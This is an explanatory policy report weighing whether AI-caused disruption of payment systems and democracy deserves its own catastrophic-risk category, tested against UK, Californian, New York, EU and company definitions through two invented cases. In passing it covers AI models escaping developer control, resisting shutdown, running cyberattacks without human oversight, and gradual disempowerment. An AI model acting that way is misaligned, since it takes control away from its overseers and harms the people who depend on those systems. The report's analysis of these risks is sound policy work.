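# Whether AI-caused disruption of global systems and democracy is a separate category of catastrophic harm

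## What is being decided and the terms it needs

Some researchers and officials argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could stop systems that whole countries depend on, or break democratic institutions, and that either harm would be a catastrophe even if few people died. Others accept that such things could happen but think existing lists of dangers already cover them. The disagreement has practical consequences because governments and companies use these lists to plan, and whoever writes one has to decide which dangers to list separately.

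Legislators must decide whether AI-caused disruption of global systems and democracy is a separate category of catastrophic harm when they write laws that specify which harms oblige developers of advanced AI to act. AI companies face the same decision when they write safety policies that set which dangers they will test new models for. So do officials each time they revise a national risk register, a government's list of the emergencies it plans for. Here, a separate category means an entry of its own in any of these documents, with its own measure, threshold and responsible body. Catastrophic harm means harm above a stated threshold of deaths, financial losses, lost services or lost political freedom, though laws and studies set that threshold at different levels.

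The United Kingdom is a useful example of what an entry involves because its government publishes both the list and the method. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact score draws on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. A department or other public body owns each risk and must assess it, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains.

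One of the new entries for 2026 in the UK's National Risk Register covers a cyberattack on data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that recovery would take days to weeks, and that restoring the lost information could take years. The government gives estimates specific enough to dispute: a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which here means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

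Making a department responsible for a risk does not ensure that the work gets done. Severe space weather has long been a recognised risk, yet the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that central government did not fully understand how different sectors planned to respond, and that officials had done little to test the plans. But the auditors could identify the department that now coordinates the risk and say what it should fix.

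It also matters which list a danger is on. The UK Government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over years. It treats AI as chronic, and its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, includes AI among 26 risks. Officials based the AI entry on evidence reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how risks interact, and did not place it on the 1-to-5 scale. AI in Britain therefore has an entry but no threshold, which is only part of a separate category in the sense above. When an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the chronic entry and to another register, kept by the technology department, that already includes such scenarios.

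### Cause, pathway and harm

Much of the confusion about categories comes from mixing up causes, pathways and harms. Suppose an old washing machine hose cracks, and water runs under the floor and ruins the ceiling of the flat below. The cracked hose is the cause, the ruined ceiling is the harm, and the pathway is the chain of steps between them, here the water's route through the floor. A leaking roof could ruin the same ceiling, and a cracked hose above a drain might ruin nothing. A list of household dangers can include "old hoses", "leaks" or "ceiling damage", but a list with all three counts the same flood three times.

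Lists of AI risks often mix causes, pathways and harms. "AI" is a cause, "cyberattack" is a pathway and "loss of democracy" is a harm, yet they appear side by side as if they were alternatives. The British list of chronic risks puts AI next to disinformation, which is a pathway, and biodiversity loss, which is a harm. In its chapter on particular risks, *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) has separate sections called "Infrastructure endangered" and "AI at large", although an AI-run attack on a power grid would belong in both.

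The same thing happens in lists by AI safety specialists. In a briefing written around the UK's AI Safety Summit, Alex Read of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy set out the four headings that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, uses for catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. All four are causes, but the examples under malicious use include persuasive propaganda, which is a pathway, and surveillance that helps to concentrate power, which is close to being a harm.

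Mixing causes and outcomes in one list is sometimes useful, because different people may need different entries. The people who keep intruders out of a water company's computers are not the people who drive tankers of drinking water to hospitals. In 2026 the UK Government raised "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" to the highest impact score and, in the same edition, added a cyberattack on water infrastructure as a separate risk. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the cyberattack is rated moderate. Both scores can be right because they assume different worst-case scenarios, but a reader who wants to know how bad it would be to lose the water supply will find two answers.

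The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that how to divide up harms is partly a practical matter. For example, it would be logically possible to separate the harm done by Monday's disinformation from the harm done by Tuesday's, but nobody would find this useful. The same applies to categories in a law or a register, each of which has to help someone measure, prevent or repair something.

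In July 2026 the British government added seven risks to its National Risk Register, including democratic interference, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. The entry, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material, and foreign involvement in any of these. The quoted wording lists ways democracy could be damaged but does not include the final harm they could lead to, in which voters can no longer remove their government.

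### Two invented cases

Two cases run through everything that follows. Both are invented, and their figures stay the same throughout.

In the payments case, an AI-run attack stops all payments for four days in a country of 50 million people. The country loses $6 billion of output, or $120 per person, and twelve people die. The attack destroys no property, and payments work again after the fourth day.

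A critical system is a service whose failure quickly stops many others. Examples are power, communications, transport, cloud computing and payments. The UK Government's guide describes a national power cut as a "domino effect" that runs through water, communications and transport. A payments failure would spread similarly, because a shop that cannot take money soon stops ordering stock, and a haulier who cannot buy fuel stops making deliveries.

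A natural comparison for the payments case is a conventional technological disaster, meaning a large accident in an industrial or engineered system without AI, such as a reactor explosion, a chemical release or a dam failure. Such accidents typically wreck a site and kill or injure people, while the payments case causes few deaths but an economic loss that shows up in the national accounts.

The takeover case is slower. Over six years, the government of a country of 50 million people uses AI to end competitive elections. The country's score on a democracy index, which runs from 0 (least democratic) to 1 (most democratic), falls from 0.70 to 0.25. Political scientists call a sustained decline of this kind autocratization. No deaths are attributable to the change, and there is no particular day on which the disaster happens.

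Neither case fits neatly into the British lists. The payments case falls under too many entries. Its cause is in the chronic entry for AI, its pathway is in the register's entry on cyberattacks, and part of its harm is in the new entry on "digital resilience failure", whose expected effects include the shutdown of financial systems. The UK Government's chronic analysis also mentions a cyberattack on a retail bank as a separate acute risk. Anyone assessing how ready the country was for four days without payments would have to combine information from several documents.

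The takeover case has the opposite problem. Its six years of gradual decline match the British description of a chronic risk well enough, but the entry on democratic interference covers people who attack the democratic process, and here the attacker is the government itself. That makes it hard to say who should be responsible. The minister Samantha Dixon (2026) told parliament that Britain's Defending Democracy Taskforce brings together ministers, law enforcement and the intelligence community. That membership makes sense against foreign interference, but in the takeover case ministers would be the people to guard against, and a taskforce they sit on could hardly be expected to raise the alarm.

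### Older definitions of catastrophe

The study of very large disasters is older than the present concern with AI, and its two main terms, global catastrophic risk and existential risk, are still in use. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (2008) described a global catastrophic risk as one that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and conceded that the term had no sharp definition. Existential risk is narrower. Bales uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's examples are human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

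Neither definition requires deaths. A global catastrophe can badly harm people's well-being without killing them, for example by taking away their income or freedom. The deciding factor for an existential catastrophe is permanence. A dictatorship that nobody could ever end would qualify even if it killed no one, because it would rule out every better future.

Still, the invented cases do not meet these older definitions. Fifty million people are well under one per cent of the world's population, so neither case is global. The payments case ends on the fourth day. The country in the takeover case has fallen to a score of 0.25 after six years, but that is not evidence that the fall is permanent. To meet the definitions, the payments stoppage would have to hit many countries at once and do far more damage, and the takeover would have to spread widely or become impossible to undo. The definitions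 allow harm without mass death to count as catastrophic, but they leave open whether a national law or register should use the word for something much smaller.

### Two opposing answers

People who see this as a new kind of catastrophe tend to start from how the harm develops. In a panel discussion at RAND, an American policy research institute, Benjamin Boudreaux said he was worried about "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time" rather than a sudden event. He compared AI to climate change and called it a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens the institutions and agency people need to live meaningful lives. In his view, this could happen without superintelligence if what is already happening continued. Bales describes a mechanism in which AI produces several harms at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and unemployment, which interact to make the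 total much worse than the sum of the parts. He calls some of the damage systemic, meaning that it comes from diffuse changes that many actors bring about rather than from a single actor or event. He does not claim that this will end in existential catastrophe, only that the possibility is plausible enough to examine. If he and Boudreaux are right, people using a register to score one event at a time could rate each harm as moderate and miss how severe the harms are together.

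The opposing answer is that these are familiar harms and that AI makes them likelier or larger. Nidhi Kalra, on the same RAND panel, called AI "gas on the fire" and said she worried more about the fires, meaning climate change, nuclear war, inequality and racial hatred. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar argument about cyberattacks. In a speech reported in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026), he argued that AI has not created new ways to attack but lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a new scale and pace. He also warned, in the Associated Press story that Boston 25 News ran as *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, that AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure were likely by 2028. His agency nonetheless judged in its report that attackers would more probably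 use AI to scale up existing techniques than to find brand-new vulnerabilities. The UK Government's planning follows much the same logic. The owner of each acute risk has to show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse, and the government prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. A country whose payment systems have failed needs cash, a fallback system and clear public information, whether the cause was a botched software update or an AI-run attack. On this view, AI should change the likelihood scores in existing entries, because a new entry would count the same outage twice.

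## Setting the threshold for a catastrophe

Reading the definitions in existing lists can show whether they already cover these harms. Several definitions are now law, and each contains a threshold, a rule for determining which harms are serious enough to create a duty. Whoever writes a threshold must choose a unit, such as deaths or dollars, and an amount. They must also decide whether to add many small harms together and which causes count. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have made different choices, and AI companies have made their own.

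### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it escapes the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

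Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing these risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

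New York has adopted the same threshold. An amendment to the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced an earlier term with California's "catastrophic risk" and specified that the harm must come from a single incident, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and the reports go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services.

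Each part of this definition has merit. Because either casualties or financial losses can meet the threshold, the law covers a gas release that kills sixty people without damaging property, as well as a hack that destroys a company's assets without hurting anyone. The single-incident rule prevents thousands of unrelated frauds spread over years from counting together toward the $1 billion threshold, and it provides an event from which to count the 15 days. With a closed list of causes, a developer knows in advance what to test for.

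The amounts are harder to defend. An earlier 2025 draft of SB 53 set the limit at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly analysis. By September, another Assembly analysis gave 50. There is no natural point at which an accident becomes a catastrophe, so legislators were choosing how many incidents to cover. The casualty and property limits also imply, very roughly, that one death or serious injury counts as much as $20 million of property damage.

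Numbers like these gain authority as other people reuse them. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center recently studied how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, defining "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damages. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they used these thresholds because some frontier AI laws do. This makes their work easier to compare with the law, but it isn't independent evidence that the thresholds are right.

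### Whether lost output is property

The payments case costs $6 billion, six times the limit in both states, but all of that is lost output, such as meals that restaurants did not serve and deliveries that hauliers did not make. Nobody owned those meals or deliveries before the attack, so it is hard to argue that anyone lost property. The twelve deaths are less than a quarter of the casualty limit.

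A lawyer could argue that losing access to a bank balance for four days is property damage. Both laws define property as "tangible or intangible", a bank balance is intangible property, and a customer who cannot spend her money has been deprived of something she owns. The California Legislature also instructed that SB 53 be interpreted liberally in line with its purposes. But the customer gets her whole balance back after the fourth day, so the lawyer would have to show that four days without the use of an asset counts as damage to it. Even if that succeeded, the damage would be the value of four days' use of the money, which could be much smaller than the $6 billion of output.

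Both laws exclude falls in the value of equity, meaning company shares. Shares are intangible property, so legislators had to exclude them by name if they wanted them out. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that other financial losses count, such as output that was never produced.

The drafting history is more suggestive. The earlier draft covered damage to "rights in money or property", and the payments case would have had a better chance under that wording because being able to spend one's own money sounds like a right in money. Legislators may not have meant to narrow the coverage when they changed the wording, since money is also property, but on its most natural reading the final text does not cover the payments case.

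People who summarise the definition tend to leave out the crucial word "property". Casper speaks of a billion dollars "in damages", and Cooley of more than $1 billion "in damage". Someone who knew the law only from these summaries would probably think that a $6 billion stoppage was well above the threshold.

Whether the four days without payments are reportable also depends on who controlled the model. If a criminal gang supervised the AI throughout the attack, the case would not meet the requirement that the model acted without meaningful human oversight, however much damage it did. If the model had instead escaped its developer's control, the stoppage would be reportable. Both states count loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident when it causes any death or bodily injury, and the stoppage caused twelve deaths.

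The takeover case does not meet any part of the definition. It involves no attributable deaths or loss of property, six years of decline are not a single incident, and ending competitive elections is not a listed cause. Both states also exclude lawful activity by the US federal government. A government that trained its own model would not count as a developer in New York, because the New York State Senate defined the "person" who trains a model to include only individuals and nongovernmental bodies.

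### The European Union's open definition

The EU's AI Act uses a much looser threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

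Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, gives examples that include disruptions of critical sectors and negative effects on democratic processes. It also describes a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or community. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties, but this one shows that EU legislators had in mind harms like those in the two invented cases.

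The payments case meets the definition fairly easily if it happens in an EU country. An AI-run attack on a national payment system depends on advanced hacking ability, harms public security and disrupts the market. The takeover case is less certain. It harms fundamental rights and society as a whole, but a government might be able to watch its opponents and censor the press with older, cheaper models, in which case the risk would not be specific to the most advanced ones. The harm must also have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, because that is what the AI Act is a law about, and a takeover could end a country's elections without much effect on its businesses.

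The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is supposed to give developers the more concrete guidance they need. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they are following the Act. It lists five types of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories start with those types, list the risks their model could pose, examine each one and decide which are systemic. The examples they must draw on include risks to critical infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power.

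Four risks do not depend on the developer's judgement, because every signatory must assess them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, including large-scale attacks on critical systems
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

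The payments case comes under cyber offence. The takeover case comes under harmful manipulation only to the extent that the government uses AI to change what people believe. If the government mainly uses AI to identify protesters or to replace officials who might refuse an order, the case falls under the longer list, where each developer decides whether the risk is systemic.

This arrangement combines an open list with a closed one. The open list makes it less likely that a serious risk goes unexamined because nobody thought of it in 2025, and the closed list sets a minimum that every signatory must meet. The drawback is that two companies can examine the same danger to elections and reach different conclusions about whether they have to act.

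### Whether a four-day stoppage is irreversible

Systemic risk is about harm that might happen. For harm that has already happened, the AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
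- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how officials propose to interpret these words. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and expressly excludes general-purpose models. But the Code applies the same phrase about infrastructure to general-purpose models, so the draft is a useful guide to what it might mean there.

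Under the draft, a disruption can be serious if it disrupts social and economic activities, as four days without payments certainly would. It must also be irreversible. The draft's indications of irreversibility include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the permanent loss of a critical part that takes years to replace, and the loss of essential records, such as those of financial transactions, that nobody can reliably reconstruct. In the payments case, the attack destroys no property and payments resume after the fourth day, so the stoppage is reversible and does not meet the definition unless the attack also wiped out transaction records.

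The twelve deaths do meet the European threshold, because one death is enough and the link can be indirect. The payments case is therefore a serious incident in Europe because people died, not because a country of 50 million people could not pay for anything. If nobody had died, the $6 billion in lost output would not have made it one. The draft treats property damage as serious when the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and lost output fits that definition no better than it fits California's wording.

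The classification also affects how quickly a company must report an incident. Under the Code, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights. The payments case would probably fall under the five-day deadline as a cyberattack, and payments would be working again by then.

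In its draft guidance, the European Commission offers a partial remedy by saying that a company should send an initial report if it cannot yet tell after two days whether a disruption is irreversible. On the second day of a payments stoppage, nobody would know how it would end, so a provider following this advice would report it. Two days later, the disruption would prove reversible.

One sensible reason to leave out short outages is that operators of essential services already have to report severe disruptions under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, even if the damage is not permanent. An AI report for every repairable outage would duplicate some of this work. But regulators might not learn from a payment system operator's report which AI model was involved, or whether the same model was active in other countries' systems.

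Reversibility matters less elsewhere in the Code. Being difficult or impossible to reverse is one of six characteristics of a harm that can help show a risk is systemic, along with others such as speed and the ability to set off chain reactions, but none of the six is required. A company could therefore treat the risk of a four-day payments stoppage as systemic, then find after a stoppage that it did not count as a serious disruption of infrastructure for reporting purposes.

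### Whether a six-year decline is an incident

The takeover case seems to fit the fundamental-rights part of the EU definition. The draft guidance limits this part to violations that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and ending competitive elections for 50 million people would do so. The difficulty is that the AI Act does not define "incident".

The European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Its examples are misclassifications, drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. In the takeover case, the AI spends six years doing what the government bought it to do, so there is no incident to report under this description.

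The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the draft quotes in a footnote, defines an AI incident more broadly, as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm. A series of events could last six years, and "use" includes use that goes as planned. The Commission says it wants to align its reporting with the OECD's approach where possible, so the final guidance could move closer to this definition.

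Smaller events within the six years might still count. A facial recognition system that frequently misidentified members of an ethnic minority would resemble one of the Commission's examples of a rights violation. Regulators might then receive several reports about separate systems, with no one responsible for noticing that together they described the end of competitive elections. This is a legal form of the problem of incremental harm that Benjamin Boudreaux raised at RAND.

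The draft does mention democracy elsewhere. The AI Act sets a shorter reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries, and the Commission gives "the functioning of democratic institutions" as an example of such an interest. But the infringement must also be a serious incident in its own right, and it must affect people in at least two other member states or, under an alternative test, at least three in all. The takeover would not qualify because it happens in one country.

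### What the companies count as severe

OpenAI uses a far higher threshold than California. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. "Economic damage" suits the payments case better than "property" because it includes lost output. But the stoppage would fall far short of the required amount. At $1.5 billion a day, it would have to last more than four months to cost $200 billion, or hit more than thirty similar countries at once.

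The payments case falls outside California's definition because of the unit and outside OpenAI's because of the amount. The amount is easier to argue about. Anyone who thinks $6 billion is catastrophic can say that OpenAI's threshold is too high, and OpenAI can reply that its framework sets out when a model needs exceptional safeguards, which justifies a higher threshold than a duty to file a report does.

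The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has no equivalent number. It describes capabilities that could lead to harm "at severe scale" and leaves the company to judge what that means, so outsiders have no figure they can use to check whether the payments case qualifies.

The companies also disagree about persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the dangers its framework tracks. OpenAI chose to address persuasion by investigating misuse and through its rules for model behaviour and customer use, which include limits on political campaigning and lobbying. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. This category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This report discusses the evidence on how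 persuasive models are alongside the other threats to democratic institutions.

Neither approach covers the takeover case well. OpenAI's definition requires mass casualties or enormous economic damage, and the takeover case involves neither. Google DeepMind's could cover a propaganda campaign, but a government can end competitive elections without changing anyone's mind, for example by using AI to find and disqualify opposition candidates.

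The table below shows the results if each law applies in the country concerned and covers the AI model involved. The last row is a proposal, discussed next.

| Definition | Payments case | Takeover case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California Legislature) and RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | Probably outside: too few deaths, and lost output is not naturally "property" | Outside: no deaths, property loss, single incident or listed cause |
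| AI Act, systemic risk | Inside | Arguable: harms rights and society, but may not need advanced models or affect the EU market |
| Four specified risks in the Code (European Commission) | Inside, as cyber offence | Partly inside, where the government uses manipulation |
| AI Act, serious incident | Inside because of the deaths; the stoppage itself is reversible | Probably outside as a whole; separate rights violations may count |
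| OpenAI, severe harm | Outside: $6 billion is far too little | Outside: no deaths or stated economic damage |
| Google DeepMind, severe harm | Unclear: no figure | Unclear: manipulation only, no figure |
| Belfer Center, major AI-enabled terrorist attack (Harvard Gazette) | Inside only if the attack is terrorism and "damages" include lost output | Outside |
| Proposed category of civic discourse and electoral processes (European Partnership for Democracy) | Outside: a different subject | Inside |

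### The demand for a category of its own

In September 2025 the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of democracy-support organisations, asked for the EU's Code to include democracy as a separate category. Its *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) proposed the heading "civic discourse and electoral processes", to cover electoral integrity, civic participation and public trust. The wording comes from the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms that already treats harm to both as a systemic risk.

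The network's case rests on gaps in the rest of the AI Act. The Act treats some election-related systems as high-risk, but only if someone intended them to influence an election or how people vote, and intent is hard to prove for a system with many uses. The Act's ban on certain manipulative systems applies only where there is significant harm and a direct causal link. The rules for general-purpose models do not explicitly mention the use of AI to influence elections. The Code was a chance to fill these gaps, but the network considers its term "harmful manipulation" too vague to do so. It wants developers to consider specific threats, including synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, forged election records, smear campaigns against civil society groups, and governments that use AI without explaining how they reach decisions.

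The network overstates its case when it claims that the Code mentions democracy-related risks only under harmful manipulation. The Code also includes "democratic processes" and "concentration of power" among the examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks. The network's practical complaint still holds, because a developer can consider those examples and decide that none of them is a systemic risk for its model. If the Code included a category for these risks among its specified risks, the developer would have to assess them.

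Of the definitions in the table, only the new heading would clearly cover the takeover case by subject. But most of the threats on the network's list involve someone misleading voters or tampering with an election, and only its concern about public authorities' opaque use of AI comes close to describing a government that ends elections itself. The duty would also fall on AI developers, who could refuse to supply the government or withdraw their models but could not restore the elections.

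The case for a shorter list is that a law aimed at developers should cover only harms they can test for, with rules that regulators can enforce. The Code calls for evaluations that other researchers can reproduce and that predict how a model will behave outside the laboratory. Developers can do this for cyber offence by giving a model a replica of a bank's network and seeing whether it breaks in. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that companies and government AI institutes concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and he thinks it is fairly easy to predict how these could cause great harm.

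Manipulation is harder to test, but a developer can at least recruit volunteers and measure whether a model changes their opinions. It cannot run an experiment to find out whether voters will still be able to remove their government in six years, because that depends on courts, police and political parties as well as on the model. A regulator would find it just as hard to prove that a developer had underestimated the danger, and a duty will change little if nobody can show that a company has broken it. The network itself complains that intent and causation are hard to prove under existing rules, and a new category would not remove that difficulty.

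This is a good reason to be careful about what a law requires of developers, but a weaker reason to leave the harm out of a national risk register. Officials already assess dangers such as severe space weather without laboratory tests, and a register is meant to help governments prepare and carries no fines.

### Exclusion by wording

Some of the exclusions in these laws are deliberate. California's legislators decided not to count falling share prices, lawful federal activity or information already available to the public, and anyone who disagrees can see what they decided and argue against it.

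By contrast, nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act indicates that legislators considered a national payments stoppage and judged it too minor. They chose the word "property", which suits explosions and thefts but happens to leave out harm that consists of work not done. As a result, an attack that destroyed $1.1 billion of equipment and stopped payments for an hour would meet the threshold, while one that stopped payments for four days and cost the country $6 billion probably would not.

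The word "irreversible" has a similar effect in Europe. EU legislators presumably considered disruption of critical infrastructure important, since they set a two-day deadline for reporting it, against ten days for a death. But engineers eventually repair most power cuts and computer failures, so the word excludes nearly all of them from the category with the shortest deadline. The takeover case is missing for the more basic reason that thresholds built around incidents cannot capture a gradual change.

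If these definitions leave out a harm without a stated reason or an explicit exception, whether that harm is catastrophic is still an open question. Its absence is therefore not an official finding that it falls short of catastrophe.

Correcting the wording is easier in some places than others. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, starting by January 2027, but its remit doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk." In New York, the new office must publish an annual report from 2028 with any changes it recommends to the law, so it could propose counting lost output. The European Partnership for Democracy hopes to add its category when the EU reviews the Code. Removing the word "irreversible" would take new legislation because it is in the AI Act itself.

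## Choosing a test for a separate category

When a law leaves out a harm because of one badly chosen word, legislators can often fix the law by changing that word. California could cover the payments case by counting lost output as well as property damage, without creating a new category. Anyone who wants a separate category therefore has to show that the harm differs from those already on the list in a way that changes what people should do about it.

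### The four tests

A test for a separate category can ask whether a harm differs from those already listed in how it comes about, the unit used to measure it, how recovery happens or the response it requires. The result of each test depends on the list, because a harm missing from California's law may already be in Britain's register.

A harm passes the pathway test if at least one step leading to it is missing from every existing entry, because officials could then guard against everything listed and still miss it. It fails if AI only makes familiar steps faster, cheaper or more common, since officials can record that by raising the likelihood score of an existing entry. The British register already includes cyberattacks on infrastructure, so the payments case would need a new step to pass. The takeover case passes more easily, because the entry on democratic interference doesn't cover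 a government that ends elections itself.

The unit test measures how much of the harm goes uncounted when officials convert it into units the list already uses. The British register has a score for economic damage, so officials there could record the payments case in dollars and deaths and leave little out, which means the case fails the test. In California, where the only financial unit is property damage, most of the $6 billion would go uncounted, so the case passes. The takeover case has no deaths and no stated cost, and a fall on a democracy index has no obvious equivalent in dollars or deaths. Still, passing this test alone may show only that an existing entry needs a second unit.

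For recovery, we compare what a disruption would require with the plans for harms already on the list. Needing different work, or years where existing plans allow for days, counts for a separate category, while a job the same repair teams could do in about the same time counts against one. Engineers restoring payments after an attack would do much of what they do after a failed software update, although they would also have to make sure the attacker was gone. Engineers could not restore competitive elections, and it is harder to say whether anyone could, or whether authoritarian rule might become permanent.

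A harm passes the response test if preventing, detecting or managing it needs a different organisation, a new legal power or preparations that no existing plan includes. A payments stoppage calls for cash and fallback systems whatever caused it, so those measures alone would not make it pass. But if one AI model were attacking many banks at once, officials might need its developer to shut it off, and a plan for ordinary outages would probably not include contacting the developer. The takeover case needs a watchdog that ministers do not control.

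These tests should not carry equal weight. In a national register, the response test matters most, because a separate entry that doesn't change anyone's job is only a label. The other three tests are mainly reasons to expect that the response will differ. In a law with a threshold, the unit test can be decisive by itself, because a harm measured in a unit other than the threshold's never triggers the duty. Passing the pathway test alone is weak evidence for a separate category, because almost any two disasters differ in some step. A list that separated them all would be as useless as the one in Bales's example, which has separate entries for Monday's and Tuesday's disinformation.

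A harm can also pass all four tests without its entry needing AI in the title. Governments ended competitive elections long before AI existed. If a register has no entry for this, one called "AI-caused loss of democracy" would fill only part of the gap, because governments can also end elections without AI. Putting AI in the title makes sense if AI adds a step, or requires a response, that a general entry would miss.

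### Damage that builds up

The most detailed argument for treating these harms differently concerns how they happen. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, which most earlier writers had in mind, a superintelligent system causes it in a single sudden disaster. In the accumulative version, smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weaken the systems a society relies on, until a further shock causes a collapse from which the society cannot recover.

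Her accumulative hypothesis has three premises. Local harms can add up across parts of society, often after a delay. Changes in a few important systems can alter the rest, so AI doesn't have to be connected to everything. The effects also run in several directions. For example, AI might change the economy, which changes politics, which changes how people use AI.

Under these premises, repeated disruptions reduce a society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Once resilience is low enough, a modest shock causes one system to fail, the failure spreads to systems that depend on it, and the failures make each other worse. The size of the final shock is therefore a poor predictor of the damage.

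If this is right, a four-day payments stoppage could turn out very differently in two countries of the same size, even though both would get the same score in a register that rated only the attack. In one, people believe the central bank's announcement that their money is safe, and they wait. In the other, people have stopped trusting anything official after years of faked announcements, so they empty the shops and the stoppage becomes a wider panic.

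Kasirzadeh illustrates the chain with an invented scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilization and rights infringement. It begins in 2035 in a world full of connected devices. Convincing fakes and mass surveillance have eroded trust, and by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

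The argument is weakest in its last step, from a terrible disaster to a permanent one. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but societies recovered from it, and the connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines. Kasirzadeh would need to explain why recovery would fail everywhere, and interconnection alone doesn't explain that.

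In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that several steps separate an AI failure from an existential catastrophe, including the spread of the harm, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure of recovery. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that AI could cause severe disruption supports the early steps, but it isn't evidence that recovery would fail. The paper applies the same standard to gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back.

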